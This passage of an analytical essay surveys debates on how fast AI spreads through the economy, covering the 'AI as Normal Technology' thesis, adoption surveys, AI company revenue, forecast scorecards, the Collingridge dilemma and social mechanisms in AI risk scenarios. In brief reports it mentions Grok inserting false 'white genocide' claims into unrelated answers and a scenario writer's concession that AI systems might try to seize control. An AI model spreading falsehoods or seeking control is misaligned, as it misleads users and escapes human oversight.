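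Third, the barrier must persist as models become more capable. The offensive vaccine analogies failed this test because an improved model no longer produced them, so they were a technical shortfall. To test the designers' complaint about checking, a researcher could return to the same team after a new model arrives and again count the hours spent checking. The researcher should set the waiting period in advance, because organisations take time to adjust and low use in the first month proves little. It also helps to record any changes in rules or training during that period, so that their effects can be separated from the new model's.

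The scientists' objection about learning will probably pass the third test, because the better a model solves physics problems, the more easily students can avoid solving them. Liability is harder to predict. More accurate tools should lead to fewer claims, but a doctor who expects courts to be harsher about AI errors may keep refusing to use them until a court has decided a case.

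## Has the spread of AI borne out the forecasters or their critics?

As of December 2026, each side has been right about different things. AI's capabilities grew faster than most forecasters expected, and hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots within three years. But AI assisted only about 6% of American working hours in 2025, and economists can barely detect its effect on national output or total employment. Critics of technological determinism expect this kind of gap between capability and effects, but many forecasters expected it too. The two camps now disagree mainly about how long it will last.

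### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest application of the sociologists' critique to AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that institutions will shape its effects as they shaped those of earlier technologies. The term does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they put electricity and the internet in the same class. They explicitly reject technological determinism. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and present this as the median outcome without giving probabilities.

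The prediction depends on treating invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion as separate processes that run at different speeds. Narayanan's lecture slides on the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage its own example, measure and speed limit. They divide diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, in which organisations, laws and norms change.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits the speed |
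|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Standard tests (benchmarks) | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much a product helps its users | A capable model is not yet a reliable product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
| Adaptation | Products tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

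It is easy to underestimate the difference between what an AI agent can do and how reliably it does it. If an agent handles an insurance claim in 20 steps and gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete only about 36% of claims without a mistake. At 99% per step, it will complete about 82%. A demonstration would look impressive at either level, but even 82% may be too low for an insurer to leave the agent unsupervised.

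Slow adoption can also hold back innovation. Narayanan's example is the self-driving car, which took decades. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), a column on the essay, explains that self-driving cars need experience of rare events, such as a box falling off the lorry ahead. If this happens once in a million miles, a hundred test cars each driving 50,000 miles a year will meet it about five times a year. Ten thousand cars would meet it 500 times, but no city is likely to admit that many until they can handle such events.

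*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) restates the thesis that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI that improves its own design will not remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological, and say that the core of the thesis is this causal framework rather than any particular impact. The framework is hard to test because it fits both fast and slow change, as long as deployment comes between capability and effect. The prediction about decades is testable, but far too little time has passed in the twenty months since the essay.

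Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument about slow diffusion to the economy. In May 2026 they pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital may need a committee's approval and a training budget before it can use AI to defend its computers, while a criminal who uses AI to break into them needs neither. Forecasts that infer how much AI will be used from what it can do are therefore much more reliable for crime than for hospital administration. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance about misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much governments spend on defences.

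### How many people and firms use AI

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022, one of the fastest starts of any software product. By October 2025 OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users, and the number has grown since. Someone who asks one question a week counts the same in that figure as a programmer who uses the chatbot all day. The fast start owed a lot to easy access, since users needed no new equipment and anyone with a browser could try it for free.

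Firms have adopted AI more slowly, but official estimates of how many use it depend heavily on the question asked. The table gives figures from late 2025.

| Statistical office | Firms covered | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, old wording | Firms with employees | Use in producing goods or services in the past two weeks | About 10% |
| US Census Bureau, new wording | The same | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | About 17% |
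| UK Office for National Statistics | Businesses of all sizes | Use of some form of AI technology | 23% |
| Eurostat | EU firms with at least ten employees | Use of at least one technology on a list | 20% |

Reported use of AI among American firms nearly doubled in the few weeks around the change of wording, but actual use did not grow that much. Under the old question, a bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no, because it did not use AI to make bread. The wording also explains much of the difference between the old American figure and the British one, which might otherwise suggest that British firms were more than twice as advanced.

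Comparisons over time are more reliable when the survey question stays the same. The British share rose from 9% in September 2023 to 23% two years later, and the EU share rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. These increases are fast for a business technology, and the figures probably understate use at the end of 2026.

Differences in AI use within the EU count against a purely technical explanation of its spread. In 2025 about 42% of Danish firms used AI and about 5% of Romanian ones, although both could buy much the same products. Across the EU, about 55% of large firms used it, compared with 17% of small ones. Large firms can spread the cost of learning about a new tool over more work, as Iowa's bigger farms could with hybrid corn. Some of the gap between countries may still be technical, since language models have generally worked better in some languages than others, and some must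 come from differences in their industries.

### How much of their work they do with it

Narayanan's slides contrast breadth with depth. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. The sum behind the estimate is simple:

gain in productivity = share of hours with AI × gain in those hours

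His figures imply a gain of a quarter in the hours when people use AI, since 0.25 × 3.5% is 0.875%.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly survey Americans about their use of AI. They estimate that in August 2025 about 55% of working-age adults used it, and that workers spent 5.7% of their working hours using it. If AI made those hours a quarter more productive, overall productivity would be about 1.4% higher than without it. That would be worth a large sum of money, but over nearly three years it is only about half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from the usual ups and downs in productivity growth.

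Hours of use will become a worse measure of how deeply people use AI as agents take over longer tasks. A programmer who spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works all night counts as having used AI for ten minutes. A low share of hours was good evidence of shallow use in 2025, when most people typed questions into a chatbot, but the same share in 2027 might not be.

### What customers pay

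Revenue is another measure of depth of use, because heavy users pay more. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest sellers of language models. Annualised revenue is recent sales projected over a year, so sales of $5 billion in a month become $60 billion. The combined figure tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye think companies of this size have rarely or never grown so fast.

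The $105 billion is also only about a tenth of 1% of world output, so record sales growth is compatible with small effects on the whole economy. Some of the money pays for experiments that firms will abandon. But the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling, so revenue understates the growth in use.

OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. On 29 September 2026 the Axios reporter Madison Mills wrote in *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) gave the figure as $50 billion. Sources told Mills that the $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's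 revenue by Anthropic's method. The difference in method also affects comparisons between the companies, such as the second-quarter one in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026).

By a rough calculation, the way partner sales are counted could change the total by about $35 billion. The two OpenAI figures are in the ratio 7 to 5. You and Bye put OpenAI at just over $40 billion in the summer and Anthropic at $65 billion. If that ratio held for both companies at the time, the total would be about $121 billion with partner sales counted in full and about $86 billion with only each company's own share counted. Anthropic's true ratio may be quite different. Independent estimates also vary, and Axios (2026) reported one of about $120 billion in July.

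### Output and jobs

Researchers have measured large gains from AI on particular tasks. Won Ik Cho, Seong-hun Kim and Geunhye Kim, in a 2026 paper on AI and productivity also called *Position*, cite an experiment in which AI raised the productivity of customer support agents by 15% on average and that of the least skilled by about 36%. In another experiment, management consultants with AI did better on tasks within the model's abilities and worse on a task outside them. Early gains did not extend to every kind of work. In METR's first trial, programmers took longer with AI.

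AI has had little visible effect on national economic figures so far. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) noted in May that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. In October Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also saw no large effects on output or employment.

Studies of AI's effect on jobs disagree. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found minimal effects in Denmark through early 2024. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used American payroll records and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Economists were still arguing in 2026 about how much of such declines AI had caused. Employers had hired many software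 staff during the pandemic, and interest rates then rose, so some of the fall might have happened without AI. One of the Stanford team's measures was an exposure score, which does not measure whether employers used AI.

The findings could all be correct. If young workers in exposed occupations were 2% of all employees and their employment fell by 13%, total employment would fall by about a quarter of 1%, too little to notice in the unemployment rate. A low unemployment rate therefore refutes forecasts of mass job losses by 2026, but not the claim that AI has already made it harder for some graduates to find work.

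### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. His forecast was about capability, but his advice also tacitly assumed that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists. Radiologists in the United States train for about five years after medical school, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have finished around the time Hinton expected AI to be better.

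Hinton's forecast about radiologists' jobs was wrong. According to Prospect, by 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, employed 55% more radiologists than when he made the forecast, which he had since withdrawn. Thompson reported in 2026 that radiologists' employment and pay were still rising.

AI has not replaced radiologists as forecast, and slow uptake explains this less well than critics of determinism might expect. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than a thousand AI devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. The Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and still hired more radiologists.

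Several explanations fit these facts. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Demand may also have grown faster than productivity. For example, if scans at a hospital doubled while AI let each radiologist read 30% more, the hospital would need about 54% more radiologists. The law and insurers may also require a doctor's signature on each report. Narayanan says the profession's growth does not seem to come from any identified capability at which radiologists outperform AI, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. His claim is stronger than the hospital figures can support, because a model that matches doctors on a test set can do worse on another hospital's patients. He and Kapoor have themselves studied AI tools for predicting sepsis that often failed in hospitals for technical reasons.

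The Mayo Clinic is also an unusually wealthy hospital and may have hired radiologists because it was attracting patients from elsewhere. Its hiring refutes the advice to stop training radiologists, but it can't show which obstacle kept them in work.

### Todd's scoring of the forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared predictions with events. It concluded that superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's examples mix capability, adoption and economic effects, which the table separates.

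| Kind | What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Capability | Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
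| Capability | Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | Apparently solved in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |
| Adoption | Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Adoption | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | About $100 billion by July 2026 |
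| Effects | Large changes in GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

Todd's title fits capability much better than adoption. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath, and the actual figure was 94%. In odds, those are 0.47 and about 16, so he was out by a factor of more than 30. The forecast for work tasks was out by a factor of about 1.5. The comparison is a little unfair to the capability forecasters, because they were looking more than a year ahead and the work-task forecasters only a few months.

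Todd's revenue total does not depend on the OpenAI figure that Axios corrected. It describes July, when Epoch AI, the research group that compiled it from company disclosures and press reports, was using a figure of a little over $40 billion for OpenAI. But the total adds Anthropic's gross sales to OpenAI's net sales. The least favourable of the rough calculations above reduces it to about $86 billion, slightly below what superforecasters expected revenue to be five months later. So the superforecasters were still too cautious, though by less than in the headline comparison.

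Todd also reports adoption forecasts that were too high. His own median forecast for revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be overoptimistic. *AI 2027* put the leading company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, below Anthropic's actual figure of about $65 billion. However, Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

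The forecasts of economic effects give the critics some support, though it is weak. If capability produced economic effects quickly, people who badly underestimated capability should also have underestimated the effects. They did not, which suggests that the two were only weakly linked over this period. But "no large effects" by 2026 was an easy forecast, and its success does not show what will happen by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a similar pattern in a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*. They found his description of the technology of 2026 eerily accurate, but his predictions about its social effects mostly wrong in direction, as he conceded.

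Narayanan and Kapoor were less accurate about invention. In his slides, Narayanan suggested that learning from the internet was over and that AI would now have to learn by doing, so adoption would limit the speed of innovation. Yet models improved very quickly in mathematics and programming in 2025 and 2026. A computer can check many of the answers in these fields, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts without waiting for customers to use it. The argument remains plausible for driving or nursing, where mistakes have to happen in the real world before anybody can learn from them.

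### Is AI spreading in an ordinary way?

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology studies, thinks the spread of AI has been so normal that it is boring. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians that he published in November, he draws on Rogers, Barley, Orlikowski and others to describe adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people learn. In his account, hype makes people experiment. Early adopters show others what a tool can do, and the others try it on their own work. They keep using it if it helps and stop if it doesn't. He accepts that AI is useful, including for historical research.

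The description fits much of the evidence, such as the finding that scientists tended to take up AI after working with people who had already used it. It concerns how people come to use a technology, not how fast, so the gain of 100 million users in two months does not contradict it. But it would fit equally well if AI reached every office within five years and replaced half the staff. Vinsel says "to date", and his evidence gives no reason to expect that effects will take decades.

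He makes an exception for workers whose managers force a tool on them, and treats those managers as the real adopters. The exception matters for AI because many firms are pressing their staff to use it. Experience with the tool then has less influence on whether people use it, at least until managers can tell whether it is paying for itself.

Several writers accept much of this evidence but still reject the word "normal". Prospect's columnist expects AI to spread much as Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but objects that people cannot understand AI systems as they understand ordinary machines. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects for about a day. The objection is fair, but a firm that cannot predict what a system will do has good reason to introduce it slowly, so AI's unpredictability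 may help keep its spread to an ordinary pace.

Thompson raises a more serious difficulty, which is that AI, unlike earlier technologies, may soon design its own successors. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who sees a 60% chance of this happening by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the important limits are outside the technology. If they are right, hospitals, courts and factories would still change at their own pace even if AI improved itself very rapidly.

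### Will more capable AI remove the constraints?

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, use the term "diffusion crux" for the question of how quickly artificial general intelligence (AGI) would transform the economy once it existed. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The question is separate from how soon AGI will exist, so a person can expect AGI within a few years and slow economic change after it.

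People who expect rapid change think that AI will do much of the integration work itself, as Aschenbrenner argued. An agent might read a firm's old records, convert them to one format, write the missing software and teach the staff to use it. They also expect competition to push firms to adopt AI quickly. People who expect slow change reply that better models will not make regulators, courts and unions work faster, and that physical industries would still have to build robots and factories.

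Sarma and colleagues report a survey that seems to show that AI researchers expect AI to spread slowly. The median respondent in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only in 2116. Sarma and colleagues take the second date to include economic deployment. But respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year gap is poor evidence about how fast AI will spread. It may only show that people give later dates for whole occupations than for tasks.

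Cho, Kim and Kim argue in *Position* that better AI moves the constraints instead of removing them. Their model includes a number F, between 0 and 1, for how readily an organisation changes its objectives to make use of AI. If T is the share of tasks that AI could help with, then in simplified form

share of tasks done with AI = F × T

Suppose inflexible objectives limit an organisation to using AI for half of the tasks it could help with. When AI could help with 40% of tasks, the organisation uses it for 20% and misses the other 20%. When AI could help with 80%, the organisation uses it for 40% and misses 40%. Inflexible objectives therefore make the organisation miss more opportunities to use AI as AI improves. Researchers who make this argument also expect unequal access to AI to matter more, because workers who have it will pull further ahead of those who don't.

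But in this example use also doubled, without any change in the organisation. The model also assumes that F does not depend on how good AI is, which is the question in dispute. If competitors or helpful agents pushed F up to 0.75, the organisation would use AI for 60% of tasks and miss only 20%, as little as before. Cho and his colleagues assert that human factors are structural features of organisations, not temporary frictions. That may be true, but their equations cannot show it.

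In two cases from 2026, constraints seem to have moved rather than disappeared. In software teams, AI agents wrote more code, and reviewing it became the bottleneck. In May, Google said a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out in their newsletter that the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines and that Google had not explained how much human effort went into it. They still counted the project as evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods. People had to do less programming, but somebody had to specify in great detail what the program should do. Neither case settles the dispute, since later models may review code and write specifications too.

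Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence will gradually settle the question, because people who expect rapid change can always say that today's systems are too weak to count. They think settling it may require watching far more capable systems meet real obstacles. But Aschenbrenner's mechanism should have observable effects sooner, unless it works only above some threshold of capability. Researchers could compare similar firms that introduced AI for the same job in 2024 and in 2026, counting the hours each spent in its first year of using AI on training, integration, checking and approval per hundred tasks done with it.

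If the hours spent on integration, checking and approval all fell sharply, better AI would be removing the constraints. If integration hours fell while checking and approval hours rose, the constraints would be moving from integration to checking and approval. The comparison should include workplaces whose rules did not change, such as hospitals where a doctor must still sign every report. If those hospitals handed much more work to AI in 2026 than in 2024, better AI would have weakened even an obstacle that seemed independent of it.

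Competition needs a separate test, because it might have an effect even if no old firm becomes more flexible. When factories ran on steam, a newcomer could build an electric mill while established owners kept the engines they had paid for. Researchers could look for new accountancy or insurance firms organised around AI, and measure whether they charge less and how fast they win customers from older rivals. If customers switch quickly, the time that old firms take to reorganise will matter much less. Where a law requires a person to do the work, new firms must obey it too, so Dafoe's competitive pressure can come only from countries with different laws.

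## Is it worth studying social constraints before a technology has spread?

Studying social constraints early is worthwhile if researchers can name a specific constraint, measure it and predict how uptake will respond when it changes. A list of barriers that is compatible with any outcome is much less useful. A good early study can improve forecasts and policy, help people steer a technology while it is still easy to change, and correct misleading claims about the future.

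### Forecasts and policy

A forecaster who knows when a constraint will end can include that date in a model. In the earlier dishwasher example, restrictive leases excluded 40% of homes, and uptake was 49% after ten years. If parliament has passed a law that ends the restriction after year ten, and tenants then buy dishwashers as readily as everyone else, the Bass equation gives an uptake of 89% in year 15, compared with 58% under the old leases. A forecaster who looked only at the first ten years of sales would expect uptake to level off at 60%, because those sales don't reflect the coming change in the law.

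In practice, a forecaster can know when one barrier will be removed without knowing how many others remain. The American payment code for automated eye examinations, for example, had a known starting date, but use stayed low afterwards.

Early study can also show governments which constraints they can change. Medicare could rewrite its payment rules for telehealth within weeks, but it could not remove the limits of video. An official who knows only that few patients use video can't tell whether payment or the technology is the problem. Some constraints are worth keeping. A rule that a doctor must sign every scan report slows the use of AI, but the doctor may catch mistakes, and a hospital that drops the rule and dismisses its radiologists will find it hard to go back.

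### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, is about this difficulty of going back. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. In 1900, for example, a city could easily have planned its streets for fewer cars, but nobody knew that cars would cause smog. When a chemist traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, much of the city already depended on driving.

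Collingridge saw a use for early study even though his dilemma implies that nobody can foresee a technology's effects. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he advised people to keep several options open and choose technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct. His warning signs were long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, which he found in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. An official can check for these signs before a technology spreads, without having to predict its effects.

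Flexibility usually costs money. Suppose a hospital can buy an AI records system on a ten-year contract for $10 million, or through a series of one-year contracts for $11.5 million in all. Abandoning the system would add $6 million to the cost under the long contract and $1 million under the short ones. If r is the chance that the hospital will want to abandon it, the expected costs in millions of dollars are 10 + 6r and 11.5 + r, so the short contracts have the lower expected cost if r is above 30%. The hospital can therefore choose between them with a rough estimate of how likely it is to change its mind, even if it doesn't know what might go wrong.

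Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", in which a forecast can trap the people who rely on it. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow and build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers use more because supply is plentiful, demand grows as forecast, and the planners build again. Saving energy looks risky throughout, because nobody sees how much lower demand could have been.

The law professor Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compared the Collingridge dilemma with about forty years of experience and found it real but less severe than its strongest versions suggest. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways, so engineers can predict the pollution from a new engine before anyone sells it. Accidents in aviation and nuclear power are harder to predict, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run these systems and can add several layers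 of protection. Parson thinks risks are hardest to manage when they depend on how people respond, as with smartphones and driving, or when the technology is vaguely defined, as he says AI is. Social research is therefore most needed for these risks, although it is also least likely to succeed with them. Parson relies on a broad reading of cases rather than a count, and he accepts that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters.

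Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain how to identify them in advance or how to give them real influence. Winner made much the same complaint about studies of the bicycle.

### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

Sociologists of expectations argue that a forecast helps to bring about what it predicts by attracting money and allies. Van Lente's thesis *Promising technology* (1993), which includes the worldwide race to develop high-definition television, is an early statement of this idea. Its central claim is that people turn promises into requirements. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, because investors have to keep funding it although nobody has yet shown that it is useful. Borup,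 Brown and colleagues (2006) wrote an editorial introduction to the subject, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling, is the standard example of a technology that arrived on schedule. The process had four steps:

1. Somebody makes a forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975.
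2. The forecast attracts allies. Moore wanted to encourage customers to design computers around the most advanced chips, according to Computer History Museum's *2015*. Intel also needed other companies to develop better materials and equipment, so Moore promoted the law to them too, as Christophe Lécuyer, in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), explains.
3. The promise becomes a requirement. Moore and his associates set up industry roadmaps that fixed the direction and pace of innovation, and companies treated the pace as a minimum for staying competitive.
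4. Companies meet the requirement, which confirms the forecast. The largest commercial chips went from 2,300 transistors in 1971 to 8 billion in 2015, a doubling about every two years.

Moore's law also looked accurate because people kept changing it. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) shows that Moore slowed the forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years, and that the later rate for memory chips was a doubling about every 26 months. In 1977 Moore's partner Robert Noyce republished a graph on which Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what was possible. Noyce didn't explain the selection, so readers saw smooth growth where there had been a gap of several years.

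The history of Moore's law also includes a technology that failed. In the 1970s, engineers expected charge-coupled devices, which store information as small packets of electric charge, to lead to a new kind of memory chip. Moore knew that companies were developing them and built their success into his 1975 forecast. As with Moore's law, early expectations had attracted development work and shaped the industry's plans. But the memories were sensitive to natural background radiation, and they failed. A technology that people expect to succeed can still fail because of a technical problem that engineers don't know how to fix.

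Wrong expectations can also waste money. Chipmakers generally expected that photolithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon, would stop being good enough by the mid-1980s. Some developed expensive replacements, but engineers kept improving the old method, and manufacturers were still using it decades later. The sociologist Nik Brown describes biotechnology as going through similar cycles of hype and disappointment.

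Researchers and commentators still disagree about how much of Moore's law was self-fulfilling. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* credits engineers and market incentives, and denies that anything about the law was inevitable. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* takes nearly the opposite view, because the costs of solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have also fallen exponentially. This suggests some improvement would have come without Moore's forecast, though the roadmaps may well have made it steadier. Moore's law also mainly forecasts capability, so it is only indirect evidence that predicting a technology's uptake increases it.

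### Claims that AI is inevitable

Recent critics similarly argue that people who believe AI will spread whatever they do may stop trying to influence it, and may buy it for fear of being late. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) collects cases in which individuals and groups have defied claims that AI is inevitable, grouped under the four headings in its title. In a piece for UNESCO, summarised in the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026), Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling argue that determinism is convenient for the interests that hold power over technological choices. They want researchers to expose those interests, explore a wider range of technologies and involve the public. Determinism probably is convenient for those interests, but that does not show it is false.

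Warnings about a technology, like sales talk, can assume that its effects are inevitable. In May 2026, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* advised researchers and campaigners to move public discussion away from both "inevitable harms" and corporate interests. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, traces the present debate to 1990s science fiction about a "Singularity", a moment when machines would quickly become far more intelligent than people. This history explains the form of the debate but is not evidence for or against the possibility of such machines.

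Researchers could test whether calling a technology inevitable affects its uptake. They might send a thousand firms the same factual briefing on AI, with a paragraph calling its spread inevitable added to a random half of the copies, and compare the two groups' AI purchases a year later. The effect could go either way, since some managers will hurry to buy and others will resent the pressure.

### The case against early study

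Some constraints don't exist until people use the technology. Radiologists at the two hospitals Barley studied were embarrassed to ask subordinates what an image showed, but nobody could have interviewed them about this before the CT scanners arrived. A study done too early may record guesses, as the 2023 workshops on generative AI partly did. But many constraints are older than the technology. Laws, payment codes, licensing rules and promotion systems can be studied in advance, and the consulting firm Orlikowski studied had its "up or out" system long before it bought Lotus Notes. Early research should concentrate on these and leave new habits and working relationships to pilot projects.

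A list of barriers can also fit any outcome. If a researcher says that cost, distrust, poor training and regulation hold back AI in schools, low adoption can be attributed to those barriers, and high adoption to schools overcoming them. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski's forecast of gradual AI diffusion is similarly hard to test because it gives no dates. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating how large they expect each barrier's effect to be, and when, before the results are in. Few existing critiques do this, so the objection applies to much of the literature, but not to the study of social constraints itself.

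Perhaps the most serious practical worry is that predictions of slow uptake will make people complacent about risks. If hospitals need ten years to adopt AI, a minister may conclude that there are ten years in which to write the rules. But criminals do not need a committee's approval, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out about cyberattacks, and a developer can use a new model internally as soon as it is ready. A study of constraints should therefore give separate estimates for different users, including those who face hardly any. Collingridge's argument also gives the minister a reason to start early, since rules are easiest to introduce before a technology spreads.

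The last objection is that critics of inevitability may be campaigners themselves. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* openly calls for collective action. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Audrey Watters (2026) rejects both the belief that people must surrender to AI and Narayanan and Kapoor's description of it as normal, which she thinks contains a hidden assumption that progress is inevitable. She also says that AI does not work as advertised. That is still true of some products, but it is out of date as a general claim, given AI's progress in mathematics and programming in 2026.

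A campaigner can still be right, and companies that sell AI have a stake in the opposite conclusion. It makes sense to judge both by the same standard and ask what evidence would change their minds. People have a choice about nearly every technology, but knowing this doesn't help a forecaster estimate how many will refuse. A researcher who sets out to encourage refusal may have the reverse of Rogers's pro-innovation bias and overlook people who find the technology useful.

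### Social mechanisms in AI scenarios

The need for testable claims is clearest in scenarios about AI's long-term risks. In *Why do we need social singularity* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticised a group of scenarios about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over more of the work. He thinks they describe how each change makes the next one worse but leave out opposition that could slow or reverse the process.

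Jedlička's remedy is to specify social mechanisms, the recurring ways people and institutions affect a technology's use and consequences. The table lists his five kinds. The measures in the last column are suggestions and do not come from Jedlička.

| Mechanism | How it could change the course of AI | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People act on what they believe AI is doing, as bank customers who fear a collapse can cause one | Job losses that the public blames on AI, compared with employers' records |
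| Mobilisation and countermobilisation | People who lose from AI organise, and so do people whose income depends on it | Strikes, union agreements and new laws on AI |
| Path dependence and lock-in | Early choices become expensive to reverse | The cost to a firm of changing its AI supplier |
| Divergence between countries | Different laws and welfare systems make AI spread at different speeds | Use of the same product before and after one country changes its rules |
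| Attachment and reactance | Some people bond with AI companions, while others resist what seems to limit their freedom | Repeated surveys of the same people |

Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity". A technological singularity would be a threshold in AI itself, such as a system that rapidly improves its own design. A social singularity would be a reaction to people's expectation of that threshold, strong enough to redirect the development of AI. It could come first and even prevent the technological one, in which case the forecast would have helped prevent what it predicted. Ordinary protest or regulatory delay would not count as a social singularity.

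Jedlička's historical evidence shows more clearly that opposition existed than that it was powerful. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but he accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He also cites the British law of 1846 that settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. The law affected the railways' design, but Britain would have had railways with either width. Dafoe could accept both examples, because he grants that people can choose the details of a technology and resist it for a time.

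Jedlička concedes that the outcomes of such conflicts are indeterminate, that he gives no systematic procedure for building scenarios, and that AI systems might try to seize control whatever the public does. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them, so even a decade without unrest couldn't be evidence against his view. His list is useful for checking what a scenario has left out, but it doesn't yet help anyone choose between scenarios.

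### From breakthrough to power

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Social Change* (2026) offers a more orderly model, a causal chain with seven links. For example, a scientific breakthrough might produce capable language models, and a software company might turn one into a product that searches contracts. A large law firm adopts the product and now works faster than its smaller rivals. This gives it a relative advantage, which here means an advantage over other users, whereas Rogers uses the term for an advantage over an older method. Power shifts as clients move to the large firm. A regulator may then respond, perhaps by requiring a lawyer to check every search. Finally, structural constraints limit the wider effect, since the courts hear cases no faster than before.

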